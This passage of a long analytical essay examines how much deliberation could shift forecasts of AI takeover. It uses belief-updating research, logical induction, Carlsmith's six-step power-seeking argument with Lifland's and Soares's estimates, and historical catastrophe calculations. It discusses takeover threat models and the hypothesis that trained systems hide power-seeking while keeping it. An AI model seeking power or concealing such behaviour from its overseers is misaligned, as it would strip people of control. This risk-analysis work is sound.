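Because variance is measured in squared units, resolving a small share of it can move a forecast by what looks like a surprisingly large amount. If nine-tenths of the uncertainty about takeover were irreducible, someone at 35% should still expect a typical move of 15 points. Lifland's view of the uncertainty is therefore compatible with a good deal of movement, though moving from 35% to 20% only about halves the odds, and moving to 50% only about doubles them.

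Larger moves require more learning. A person who starts at 35% can be certain that her odds will change tenfold only if she expects thinking to remove at least 65% of her doubt. To consider such a change more likely than not, she has to expect it to remove at least 30%. She would be close to that minimum if, for example, she expected a 37% chance of ending at 5%, a 13% chance of ending at 84% and a 50% chance of ending at about 45%. This algebra doesn't show how much doubt thinking could really remove.

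The share of doubt that deliberation removes doesn't determine how the group's forecast moves. Removing 10% of the doubt could mean that the forecast moves 15 points every time, or that there is a 90% chance that nothing changes and a 10% chance that the group finds an argument that settles the question. Two people could therefore agree on the share and still disagree about whether the forecast would probably stay the same.

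Lifland wrote that he could end up anywhere from 10% to 90%, though he probably did not mean these as strict limits. If they were, at least 40% of his doubt would have to survive, because even at the ends of that range the remaining doubt is 0.09, against 0.2275 at the start. His 90% confidence that 3% is too low puts a much weaker limit on how much doubt thought could remove. It would fit a 10% chance of ending at 0%, a 57% chance of ending at 4% and a 33% chance of ending at 99%, in which case thought would remove nearly nine-tenths of the doubt. That would be a strange thing to believe, but it shows that the amount of doubt thought could remove depends heavily on how low his forecast could go.

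### What real forecasters do

So far, the calculation has compared only the first credence with the last. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) shows that a similar equality holds when every step in between is counted. On average, the sum of the squared changes in credence equals the reduction in uncertainty, regardless of where the information comes from or how many steps there are.

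They illustrate this with two coin tosses and a person forecasting whether both will land heads. She starts at 25%, with a doubt of 3/16. If the first toss is tails, she drops to 0% and stays there, for a total squared movement of 1/16. If it is heads, she rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 3/16, which equals her initial doubt.

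If a group starts at 35% and deliberates for 1,000 years, the equality limits its expected total movement to 0.2275. Each swing between 20% and 50% adds 0.09, so the group should expect no more than two or three such swings. Augenblick and Rabin's 2019 draft, *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, proves a limit for streams of this kind that puts the chance of 29 or more such swings below 5%. If the members kept persuading each other back and forth for centuries, they would have good reason to suspect their reasoning, even if they could not find the mistake.

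Augenblick and Rabin used the equality to test more than 590,000 forecasts of 291 geopolitical events, made by 3,408 people. Other researchers had collected the forecasts between 2011 and 2014 from volunteers who revised their figures over time. They had recruited the volunteers through scientific societies, research centres and alumni associations. On average, the forecasters moved 20% more than their drop in uncertainty could justify.

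Careless reporting probably doesn't explain the excess movement. Random error would have to be very large to produce it, with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for a forecast near 50%. People also differed fairly consistently in how much excess movement they showed. Among those who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at about 0.7 with excess movement in the second half.

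Betting markets came closer to the ideal. On Betfair, a British exchange where people bet against each other, prices for nearly 300,000 sporting events moved 4.6% too much. The excess fell to 1.2% when Augenblick and Rabin left out the smallest trades. Pooling many people's opinions may cancel some of their overreactions, which would be encouraging for a group of 100. But the bettors had money at stake and learned the result within hours, whereas the forecasters were paid only to take part, and neither group was predicting anything like AI takeover.

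The forecasters also had news to react to, so the results are only suggestive for people deliberating without new evidence. But they are a reason not to treat how far a group's forecasts move as a measure of what its members have learned. In this test, excess movement means that forecasts tend to drift back towards 50% when they shouldn't. If a group with the same habit started at 35%, its forecasts would tend to drift upwards for no good reason.

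*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak signals and too little to strong ones, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. If people respond to arguments the same way, which the paper did not test, the group would overreact to the thousands of slightly persuasive points in a long discussion and might underreact to a rare one that should change its mind.

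### Does the rule survive when the discovery is logical?

These results assume a person who receives signals from the world. When a group deliberates without new evidence, its members mostly learn what follows from things they already knew, and standard probability theory models this kind of learning badly.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains the difference using a computer whose program is known but whose output is not. Thinking can't reveal the output if it depends on an unseen coin toss, but it can if the output depends on whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even, because anyone can calculate that digit. Uncertainty that calculation can remove is called logical uncertainty. The laws of probability don't allow for it, because they make every claim at least as probable as anything that implies it. Since "1 + 1 = 2" implies every other mathematical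 truth, anyone certain of it must be certain of them all, which is the logical omniscience that Garber objected to.

Under the standard theory, a group of perfect Bayesians with the same evidence and starting assumptions would have nothing to deliberate about, because each would already know everything that followed from them. Lifland's 1,000 years of deliberation would leave their estimate unchanged. Only imperfect reasoners can change their estimates by argument alone, and the derivation of the rule isn't guaranteed to hold for them.

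Garber proposed giving logical claims coherent credences of their own. If a person does this, the law of total probability covers those claims too, and the rule holds exactly for every argument she has thought of in advance, though not for arguments she could not have listed.

The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950. Garrabrant and colleagues note that he proposed a weaker standard of consistency that a reasoner with limited time could meet. Good later called probabilities that change through calculation alone "dynamic", using chess as an example. A player's credence that she will win can rise and fall while she studies the board, though no piece moves and the rules already determine the outcome of perfect play. This describes deliberation without new evidence well, but calling the probabilities dynamic provides no rule for how they should change.

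*Logical Induction* gives a rule for how a reasoner's credences should change, using an imaginary stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's credence is the price, so a credence of 50% means she will buy or sell the share for 50 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one at a time. In *Stuff That's Happened*, Aaronson calls this a marketplace for "mathematical truth futures".

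Traders try to make money from the reasoner's prices. The paper considers every trading strategy that a computer can carry out reasonably quickly (in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). Roughly, the reasoner is a logical inductor if none of these strategies can make unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this condition and prove that it has many other desirable properties. For example, it learns to assign about 10% probability to the claim that a distant digit of π is a 7, provided there is no quick way to predict the digit.

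The "No Expected Net Update" theorem is a version of conservation of expected evidence for logical learning. It says that the gap between the reasoner's credence today and the credence she expects to have on a chosen later day shrinks towards zero over time. The proof treats her credences as market prices. If prices of some recognisable kind kept rising predictably, a trader could profit for ever by buying early and selling later. A reasoner who resists every such trader has to stop making predictable errors of that kind. She also learns to trust her future credences more than her present ones, which conservation of expected evidence requires.

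So there is a good theoretical reason to think the rule doesn't depend on where information comes from. It is much less clear whether the rule applies to 100 people deliberating for 1,000 years. The theorem describes what happens as time goes to infinity, and a reasoner remains a logical inductor even if her prices are changed on any finite number of days. Her credences could therefore drift predictably upwards every day for 1,000 years without contradicting the theorem, provided the drift eventually stopped. Garrabrant and colleagues also acknowledge that the convergence bounds are poor, and call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

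AI takeover is also a poor fit for the market, because whether it happens depends on what companies, governments and AI systems do, and no theorem will ever settle that. Logical learning can at most show people the consequences of what they already know. *Logical Induction* sets aside the mixture of logical and empirical uncertainty that people normally face, and the group would face that mixture from the first day.

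People are left with a principle weaker than a theorem. If someone knowingly expects more thinking to raise her credence on average, and she trusts that thinking, she is ignoring something she already believes. This is a mistake whether she is thinking about coins, digits or AI, and she doesn't need unlimited time to correct it.

### Adjusting now

A forecaster who expects deliberation to change her forecast should therefore make the expected change now. Suppose she says 10%, but thinks that if she spent a month studying the best arguments, she would have an 80% chance of ending at 20% and a 20% chance of ending at 5%. The weighted average of those outcomes is 17%, so she should say 17% today. She shouldn't say 20%, even though it is the most likely result, because she might end at 5% instead.

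A sceptic whose forecast is 1% can ask how likely a month of careful thought is to raise it to 10%. If the answer is above one in ten, 1% is too low. Someone at 99% can ask how likely the month is to bring her down to 90%, and the same limit applies. Lifland mentions that Carlsmith's estimate more than doubled, from 5% in his original report to above 10% by May 2022. When he was at 5%, he could consistently have given such a rise a chance of just under one half at most. The change doesn't prove that he had reasoned badly before, because events with less than an even chance often happen.

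A serious objection is that people don't have the neat sets of credences that the algebra requires. When people say 35%, they haven't calculated it from a list of possible final estimates. Much of the number comes from gut feeling, and feelings about AI can lag well behind what a person would say if asked. Someone may have believed for years that AI systems would one day hold fluent conversations, and still become much more worried on the day she first talks to one. She learned nothing unexpected that day, so if her added worry is reasonable, most of it was reasonable earlier. Vivid imagination alone could produce a similar change inside the sealed room.

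But she cannot always treat the later feeling as the better one. Someone who plans to spend a month reading about burglaries can predict that she will end up more afraid of burglars, but she would be wrong to raise her estimate of the risk in advance. Before adjusting, she has to decide whether she will be better informed or only more excited, and she can't use the rule to decide that. This is harder to judge for AI takeover than for burglary, because she can check burglary figures afterwards.

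Forecasts can also shift with mood. A person who can keep only a few considerations in mind at once may on Monday think takeover is likely, because she is thinking about how fast AI systems are improving, and on Thursday think it unlikely, because she is thinking about how many separate things would have to go wrong. If her figure swings between 20% and 50% every week, then in well under a year it will move as much as consistent updating would be expected to move it in a lifetime. She would do better to treat each day's figure as a sample and report something near the average than to believe whichever figure she has that day.

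Lifland's forecast shows how much judgement can enter between a calculation and a credence. Before he corrected his arithmetic, his calculation gave a product of 44%, which he lowered to 40% for his overall view. The corrected product was 35%, and he left it unadjusted. Each figure is defensible, since he respected people whose forecasts were higher and lower than his. But no fixed rule for combining his view with theirs is apparent from the two cases, so a theorem about coherent credences has only limited application to a forecaster who works this way.

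Someone who finds a plain error should correct it in full, even if her earlier credences implied that such a large change was very unlikely. The limits describe what she can consistently expect in advance. Using them afterwards as a reason to stay close to her old figure would protect a set of credences she probably never had.

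## How much of the uncertainty about AI takeover could thinking remove?

How far a forecaster should expect to move depends on how much of her doubt she expects thinking to remove. Probability theory doesn't determine that amount, so we have to estimate it by looking at what the doubt is about. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits the question into six steps, and Lifland got his 35% by assigning his own probabilities to them. Some of the steps depend on arguments that people could examine without new evidence. Others depend on how trained systems behave, or on what companies and governments will do decades from now.

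### The six steps

Carlsmith's argument is about what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) AI systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and they model the world well enough to represent how gaining power over people would affect those objectives. The argument covers events up to 2070, and each step assumes that the earlier ones have happened.

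Step 1 is that it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. Carlsmith gave this 65%, relying on his own forecast of AI progress, his employer's investigations and expert opinion. A group could extrapolate past progress more carefully than anyone has so far, but it could not find out whether a training method works at a larger scale without trying it. A war or a ban could also delay progress.

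Step 2 is that there will be strong incentives to build them (80%). The remaining 20% comes mostly from the possibility that planning and strategic awareness are less useful than they seem, because collections of specialised systems could do the same work. Whether they could is partly a conceptual question but mostly an engineering one. Companies have since built and sold AI agents that plan and carry out tasks over many steps, which reduces the doubt about planning but is weaker evidence about strategic awareness. A group sealed off in 2022 could have predicted these products but not observed them.

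Step 3, on alignment, is the claim that it will be much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways, in the situations they actually meet, than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith gave this 40%. The main argument that capable systems would seek power is that power helps with almost any objective, so a system that plans well has a reason to acquire it. This argument is abstract, so reasoning matters a great deal here. Some researchers have tried to prove versions of it. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to such theorems, including a theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares and another by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In 1,000 years, a group could surely work out what the theorems establish.

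A forecaster who only deliberated would still need to know whether the systems people train resemble the agents in the theorems. Carlsmith thought it plausible that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training would do much to prevent it. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, expected developers to train away the appearance of such behaviour and leave the behaviour itself. Deciding between these views would probably take experiments on very capable systems. Laws, liability and managers' tolerance for risk also matter, because they affect which systems look attractive to deploy.

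Steps 4 and 5 depend mostly on future human behaviour. Step 4 (65%) is that deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Step 5 (40%) is that this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come first and to provoke recalls, new laws or international agreements. Nobody can deduce whether those responses would be good enough. Soares pointed to the response to COVID-19 as a reason for pessimism. Carlsmith pointed to nuclear accidents, after which some countries cut back nuclear power, plausibly by too much. No AI failure has come near $1 trillion in damage, so experience has added little here.

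One part of step 5 is more open to argument. Soares thought a system would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone only within a narrow range of ability. If AI development can pass through that range in a weekend, there may be no large warning to respond to. Carlsmith had some sympathy with this argument and was considering raising his figure for the step.

Step 6 is that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe (95%). Whether this is true is largely a question of moral philosophy, though it also depends on what AI systems would do with the future. Carlsmith rejected the hopeful argument that all sufficiently intelligent beings converge on the same values because those values are right. A group deliberating without new evidence could probably make more progress on this step than on any other. But that progress would not change the forecast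 of takeover, because the step concerns how bad a takeover would be.

### Settling one step at a time

Lifland's estimates run to 2100 and Carlsmith's to 2070, which explains some of the gap between their totals. Their largest disagreements are over alignment and disempowerment. The last two columns below show how Lifland's total would change if the group revised one step and left the other five alone.

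| Step | Carlsmith | Lifland | Lifland's total if this step falls to 5% | Lifland's total if this step rises to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 80% | 2.2% | 44% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 2.1% | 41% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 75% | 2.3% | 47% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 90% | 1.9% | 39% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 80% | 2.2% | 44% |
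| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 1.8% | 37% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 35% | | |

If deliberation settled only whether alignment is hard, a drop to 5% in the probability that it is would divide the overall odds by about 22. Certainty that alignment is hard would multiply them by only 1.6.

The forecast multiplies the probabilities of six steps, so it can't be higher than the lowest of them. For a total above 90%, six equally likely steps would each have to exceed 98%. If the group left the alignment step at 75% but became certain of the other five, its forecast would still be 75%.

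The forecast could fall further than it could rise, but that doesn't make a fall more likely. Lifland gives step 3 a credence of 75%, so if he expects to end at either 5% or 100% on it, he must give 100% about a 74% chance. The small rise is then nearly three times as likely as the large fall, which offsets the difference in size.

By the previous section's measure of doubt, p(1 − p), settling alignment in this way removes only about 17% of the doubt in Lifland's 35%. If thinking could completely settle incentives, alignment and catastrophe, but left the other three steps untouched, there would be a 39% chance that at least one of those three steps turned out false, which would take the total to zero, and a 61% chance that all three were true, which would take it to 58%. That would remove about 35% of the doubt. Thinking probably couldn't settle this much, given how far step 3 depends on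 experiments, and even if it did, the only tenfold change in odds would be downward.

### The objection to multiplying steps

Like Lifland, Soares thought that multiplying the probabilities of several steps tends to push the answer down, a problem he calls the multi-stage fallacy. If people give each step something like 50% because they want to look reasonably uncertain, three steps multiply to 12.5% and six to about 1.5%, whatever the argument is about. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the method.

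He tested himself for it too. With three steps, he gave probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. With Carlsmith's six steps, his quick guesses multiplied to about 69%. He took the gap as a sign that he was also giving the later steps probabilities that were too low.

Carlsmith knew of the problem and had added a three-step version to his report, with credences of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. The agreement is weak reassurance, because he had tried to make his numbers consistent across the versions. He also restated the argument as a list of ways for things to go well. Soares replied that humanity needs only one item on that list to come true, so it is the same calculation stated in reverse.

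Soares thinks the proper comparison is a list of things that must all go right. In his example, humanity must have at least 20 years to prepare, alignment must turn out to be fairly easy, and AI researchers must work on it seriously and competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, though these aren't Soares's own numbers. Multiplying them gives a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of catastrophe.

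Under this list, a discovery about alignment can raise the chance of catastrophe a lot but lower it only a little, the reverse of the other list. The chance of catastrophe would rise to 98.5% if the group lowered the chance that alignment is easy to 5%, but would fall only to 70% if the group became certain that alignment is easy.

However, Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive even if one of the three items were missing, for example if researchers had less than 20 years but alignment was easy. If survival still had a 30% chance whenever anything on the list was missing, the overall chance of catastrophe would be 54% instead of 77.5%. His own six steps also leave out some routes to catastrophe, but he thought these would add only a percentage point or two to his 5%. He seems right that his steps are closer to being necessary than the three items are. It is hard to imagine humanity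 losing power permanently without at least $1 trillion of damage, but easy to imagine it surviving after only 15 years of preparation. This supports the structure of his argument, but people may still assign its steps probabilities that are too low.

### If the steps share a cause

Soares also argued that the steps are correlated. Multiplying the probabilities is still correct as long as forecasters estimate each one assuming that the earlier steps have happened, but that is hard to imagine properly.

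Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 38% chance that the world is fragile, meaning that AI systems are very hard to control and people respond badly to problems. In a fragile world, each of the six steps has a 98% chance. There is a 62% chance that the world is sturdy, in which case each step has a 50% chance. The probability that all six steps happen is then 35%. Each step that happens is evidence that the world is fragile, so the probabilities should climb from one step to the next: 68%, 76%, 84%, 89%, 93% and 95%. Considered alone, every step has a probability of about 68%, and someone who multiplied six of those together would get 10%, which makes the odds nearly five times too low.

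Suppose the group works out which kind of world it lives in. Its forecast goes to 89% if the world is fragile and to 1.6% if it is sturdy. Either result changes the odds more than tenfold, and on average the discovery removes about 79% of the uncertainty. When Lifland's steps were separate, fully settling three of them removed 35% of the uncertainty, although the starting forecast was the same.

So much depends on whether the steps share a cause and whether thinking can identify it. Carlsmith suggested three candidates: that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, is right in general, that AI progress will be fast and concentrated in few hands, and that civilisation is incompetent. A group could learn a lot about the first by examining Yudkowsky's arguments for 1,000 years. It could learn less about the other two, because the speed of progress depends partly on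 experiments and the competence of civilisation depends on people outside the group.

Carlsmith saw little real-world connection between how easy alignment is, when APS systems arrive and how well society responds. He therefore expected any correlation among these to come mainly from whose way of thinking is right. This supports Kiely's side of the dispute, because a group could examine ways of thinking without new evidence. But someone can be right about power-seeking and wrong about governments, so discovering whose way of thinking is right would probably be less decisive than in the invented example.

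### Decisions nobody has made yet

Thinking may be unable to remove much of the uncertainty, because many of the relevant choices lie in the future. The group could not deduce who will run the leading AI company in 2040, whether two governments will sign a treaty, or whether a tired engineer will notice a warning. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) lists many things that must go right for humanity to survive, including that the leading team does not split up or leak its methods and that staff who spot danger have enough influence to be heard. He is very pessimistic about the overall outcome, but many of the individual items could depend on a few people's characters or on what goes wrong in a single week.

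If small accidents can change whether AI takes over, more thinking can improve a forecast only up to a point. Weather forecasting has a similar limit, because tiny errors in the starting measurements grow until the forecast is useless. Politics might be more or less predictable than the weather.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) provide some direct evidence in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters gave probabilities that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The researchers chose things that change slowly to give the forecasters a fair chance. They could score the last forecasts in 2022.

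Specialists made better forecasts than generalists about nuclear weapons but not about borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on the topics where expertise hadn't improved shorter-range forecasts. If specialist knowledge doesn't help with a question five years ahead, it probably won't help much with one 25 years ahead. AI takeover is also a less familiar event than a border change.

This is limited evidence about deliberation, because the forecasters had to answer quickly. Tetlock and colleagues list the rushed schedule among the study's weaknesses, along with small samples, a crude measure of expertise and a flawed probability scale. It would be hard to assemble a better record from old predictions because, as Open Philanthropy points out, people often stated them too vaguely to check. The study makes it plausible that some uncertainty would remain after 1,000 years of thought, but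 it can't show how much.

Forecasters can also make simple mistakes about events that are irreducibly uncertain. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, independent from year to year. Over a century, the chance of at least one war is 63.4%. Some people average the yearly figures instead and answer 1%. Correcting that error multiplies the odds by about 170 without any new information about when a war might begin. A group could correct many such mistakes while the event itself remained unpredictable.

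### Outcomes that accidents may not change

The case against a large irreducible part of the uncertainty is that some outcomes don't depend on the details. Kokotajlo argues this about step 2 in his review of Carlsmith's report, in a passage that Lifland quotes. He imagines someone in 1960 who notes that experts once disagreed about whether battleships would beat aircraft carriers, and concludes that nobody should be more than 90% confident that computers will be useful in war. Kokotajlo thinks this person is confusing a hard question with an easy one. Nobody in 1960 could have listed the future military uses of computers, but it was obvious that there would be some. He thinks it is likewise obvious that APS systems will be useful for something important.

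This is a good argument for a high probability on step 2, though Kokotajlo picked his example knowing how it turned out. The argument has little effect on the overall estimate, since raising Lifland's 85% to 100% brings his total only to 41%. Someone arguing that takeover itself is overdetermined would have to show that control fails almost regardless of how people behave.

Soares argues for something close to this. He puts the chance of ruin within the lifetimes of people now alive above 90%, because he thinks most possible futures lead to ruin and only a narrow path avoids it. He accepts that the things that must go right are correlated, so humanity's chances are better than the product of their separate probabilities. He thinks the common cause is competence, and he says his confidence would collapse if humanity were about to become much more competent about AI than it is about everything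 else. So even his forecast depends on how competent people will be about AI, although he thinks the present gives strong evidence about that.

Titotal, who also commented on this piece, objected that Soares had left out the premise that an early AI system that went out of control would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the piece, defended that premise by arguing that human intelligence is far from any limit. He mentioned AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed about 2,500 years of human thinking about the board game Go after roughly 72 hours of playing against itself. Bensinger called this a strong hint, not a proof. A program can play millions of games of Go under fixed rules, whereas a system trying to take over would need factories, money or human help, and might get only one attempt.

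Comparisons with past cases don't settle the question either. In the comments on his review, Lifland suggested asking how often more intelligent beings disempower less intelligent ones, which gives a high starting estimate. Titotal suggested asking how often the side with far more weapons and people wins a war, or how often test subjects overpower their captors, which gives a low one. Arguing at length about which comparison fits best might reduce this disagreement. But titotal noted that in none of the earlier cases could the less intelligent side write the other side's brain. Nobody knows how much that matters, and finding out would take experiments.

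The outcome could also be overdetermined in humanity's favour. If every serious failure provoked a strong reaction, and developers could keep correcting their systems, takeover might fail in nearly every version of the future. An argument that chance events don't matter would therefore make a final estimate near 0% or 100% more likely, without showing which.

### Lifland's range from 10% to 90%

Lifland's remark that reflection could take him anywhere from 10% to 90% fits his doubt about extremes, since both ends are well short of 1% and 99%. Rising to 90% would multiply his odds by about 17, which counts as a far move, but falling to 10% would divide them by about five, which does not. If 10% and 90% were strict limits, then under the averaging rule he could give at most a 31% chance to ending at 90%.

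The 90% at the upper end of Lifland's range is hard to reach with his six steps. He wrote separately that his 80% for the arrival of transformative AI, which he also used for step 1, could end up anywhere from 60% to 90%. Moving step 1 across that range changes his total only from 26% to 39%. To reach 90% overall, he would have to put step 1 at 90% and become certain of the other five. He would more likely get there by no longer relying on the breakdown, perhaps because Soares had convinced him that it was biased. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for his own steps, his total ranged from about 1% to only about 40%.

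The lower end is also a little puzzling, because Lifland gave about a 10% chance to the ideal group ending at 3% or less, which is below his range. The simplest explanation is that the range describes where he might end up after more reading and discussion, while the group has 1,000 years. If so, he already expected that a group could move further than he could.

Lifland made a similar point in a reply to Titotal. Titotal thought it odd that six such speculative questions had all received answers between 75% and 95%, when the true figure for some of them might be 0.1% or nearly 100%. Lifland said it shouldn't shock anyone if the "true" estimate for at least one step was very confident, but he defended moderate numbers as the best people could manage with very limited time and reasoning ability.

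The group in his definition would have far more of both. If it found that the true figure for alignment difficulty was 1%, that alone would make its final estimate extreme. Lifland puts step 3 at 75%, so he could give that discovery up to about a one in four chance without contradicting himself.

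## Has argument alone moved estimates of catastrophe before?

Lifland granted that the true probability for one of his steps might be close to 0% or 100%, even though nobody can justify such a figure yet. Physicists have become that confident about a possible catastrophe, largely by working out the consequences of what they already knew. They have also badly misjudged a very large explosion. The well-known cases are not a fair sample, because a discussion that went on for years and settled nothing is unlikely to become famous.

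### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss atomic weapons. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which might spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe then worked on the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives Bethe's account from a 1991 interview.

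Bethe gave no probability from before or after his calculation, but the change was clearly large. He thought Teller and Oppenheimer quickly came to agree with him. At the first nuclear test, in July 1945, Bethe worried that a part he had helped design would fail, and it never occurred to him that the air might catch fire.

Emil Konopinski later did a fuller calculation, and in 1946 he, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in report LA-602. It is unclear how closely the report follows the wartime work. The three compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would add to hot air with the energy the air's electrons would radiate away. They understood the radiation and the electrical repulsion between nuclei well, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other. So they assumed something close to the worst case, in which nuclei react whenever they touch. Even then,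 the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, but only bombs far larger than any then planned could produce them. In a fireball of that size, a further cooling effect would take over.

The conclusion has held. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory, calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and 20 times as much deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) as the oceans contain.

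Attempts to estimate the probability were less successful. In a 1959 interview, the writer Pearl Buck reported that Compton would go ahead only if the chance of catastrophe was below a set limit, and that calculation had put it slightly below. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003) gives the limit as three in a million, while Horgan gives the calculated odds as slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth as much. Kent could not see how any calculation would produce such a figure, since LA-602 contains no probability and nothing from which to derive one. Bethe told him, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the figure up and that it was far too large. The argument had reassured the people who checked it, but Bethe recalled that Compton, a senior colleague, never saw the calculations and went on worrying.

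### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, smashes protons together at very high energies. Under some theories with extra dimensions of space, these collisions could create microscopic black holes. Physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate almost instantly, by a process Stephen Hawking had predicted. But nobody had observed this process, and a few researchers questioned in papers whether it always happens. Critics worried that a stable black hole could settle inside the Earth and consume it.

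The usual reply was that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, strike the Earth with more energy than the collider can produce, so any disaster the collider could cause would already have happened. This reply is incomplete because a black hole created by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth if it had no electric charge, while one created in a collider could be slow enough to stay.

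Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, closed the gap by considering white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes. If stable, uncharged black holes exist, how quickly they grow depends on the distance below which extra dimensions affect gravity. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer than the Sun's lifetime to harm the Earth. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so the survival of these stars rules out every distance at which black holes could threaten the Earth.

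Most of the inputs were already available: the laws of motion, the ages of the stars, and measurements of cosmic rays. Where a value was uncertain, Giddings and Mangano chose the one least favourable to their conclusion. For instance, they assumed that a black hole would grow as fast as possible inside the Earth and as slowly as possible inside a star.

They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", but gave no probability. Mangano spoke at a conference of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The collider has since run for years without such a disaster. But the conclusion depends on the machine's energy, and Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) re-examined the question for a proposed collider with about seven times the energy in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*.

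### Why the galaxy might be empty

In both cases, argument made a danger that had seemed possible look negligible. Reworking known facts can also make people less certain.

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why nobody had seen signs of other civilisations when the galaxy has so many stars. Researchers often use the Drake equation to estimate how many detectable civilisations there should be. It multiplies seven factors, such as the share of habitable planets on which life begins. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) found that 64% of published estimates were above 100. Taken at face value, an estimate of 100 implies a chance of only 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ that the galaxy has no other detectable civilisations.

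They argued that this confidence comes from using a single number for each factor. In their simplified example, nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises around a given star, and each factor could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for all nine gives one in a billion per star, or 100 civilisations among 100 billion stars. If the calculation instead draws each factor at random from its range, the average chance per star is still one in a billion, but the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time. This happens because the factors are the same for every star, so if several are very low, civilisations are unlikely everywhere.

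Sandberg and colleagues then did this with real estimates. When they drew each factor at random from the published values, the chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy came to 30%. When they used their own judgements of the scientific uncertainty instead, it was 52%. They called this a statement about the state of knowledge "rather than a new measurement". They had not yet taken into account that nobody has detected aliens. Doing so raised the 52% to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on how strong that evidence is.

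Nobody can check the 52% yet, because we don't know whether the galaxy is empty. The figure also depends on a judgement that the rate at which life begins is uncertain by dozens of orders of magnitude. The paragraph's mathematical point is much more secure, namely that treating a very uncertain quantity as known can produce absurd confidence about what follows.

The same correction would do little to Lifland's 35%, however, because AI takeover is one event, not 100 billion separate chances governed by the same unknown factors. If his uncertainties about the six steps are independent, the average of the product of the six probabilities equals the product of their averages, so replacing each figure with a range that has the same average would still give 35%.

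### The Castle Bravo test

On 1 March 1954 the United States detonated a new kind of hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll, in a test called Castle Bravo. The designers' best guess of its yield was 6 megatons of TNT, with a range of 4 to 8, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

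The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a reaction. Their fuel contained lithium-6 and lithium-7, and they supposedly counted only the contribution from lithium-6, although lithium-7 also produces tritium, a fusion fuel. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), a paper about how far to trust very low risk estimates, used this as its leading example of a model that left out something important.

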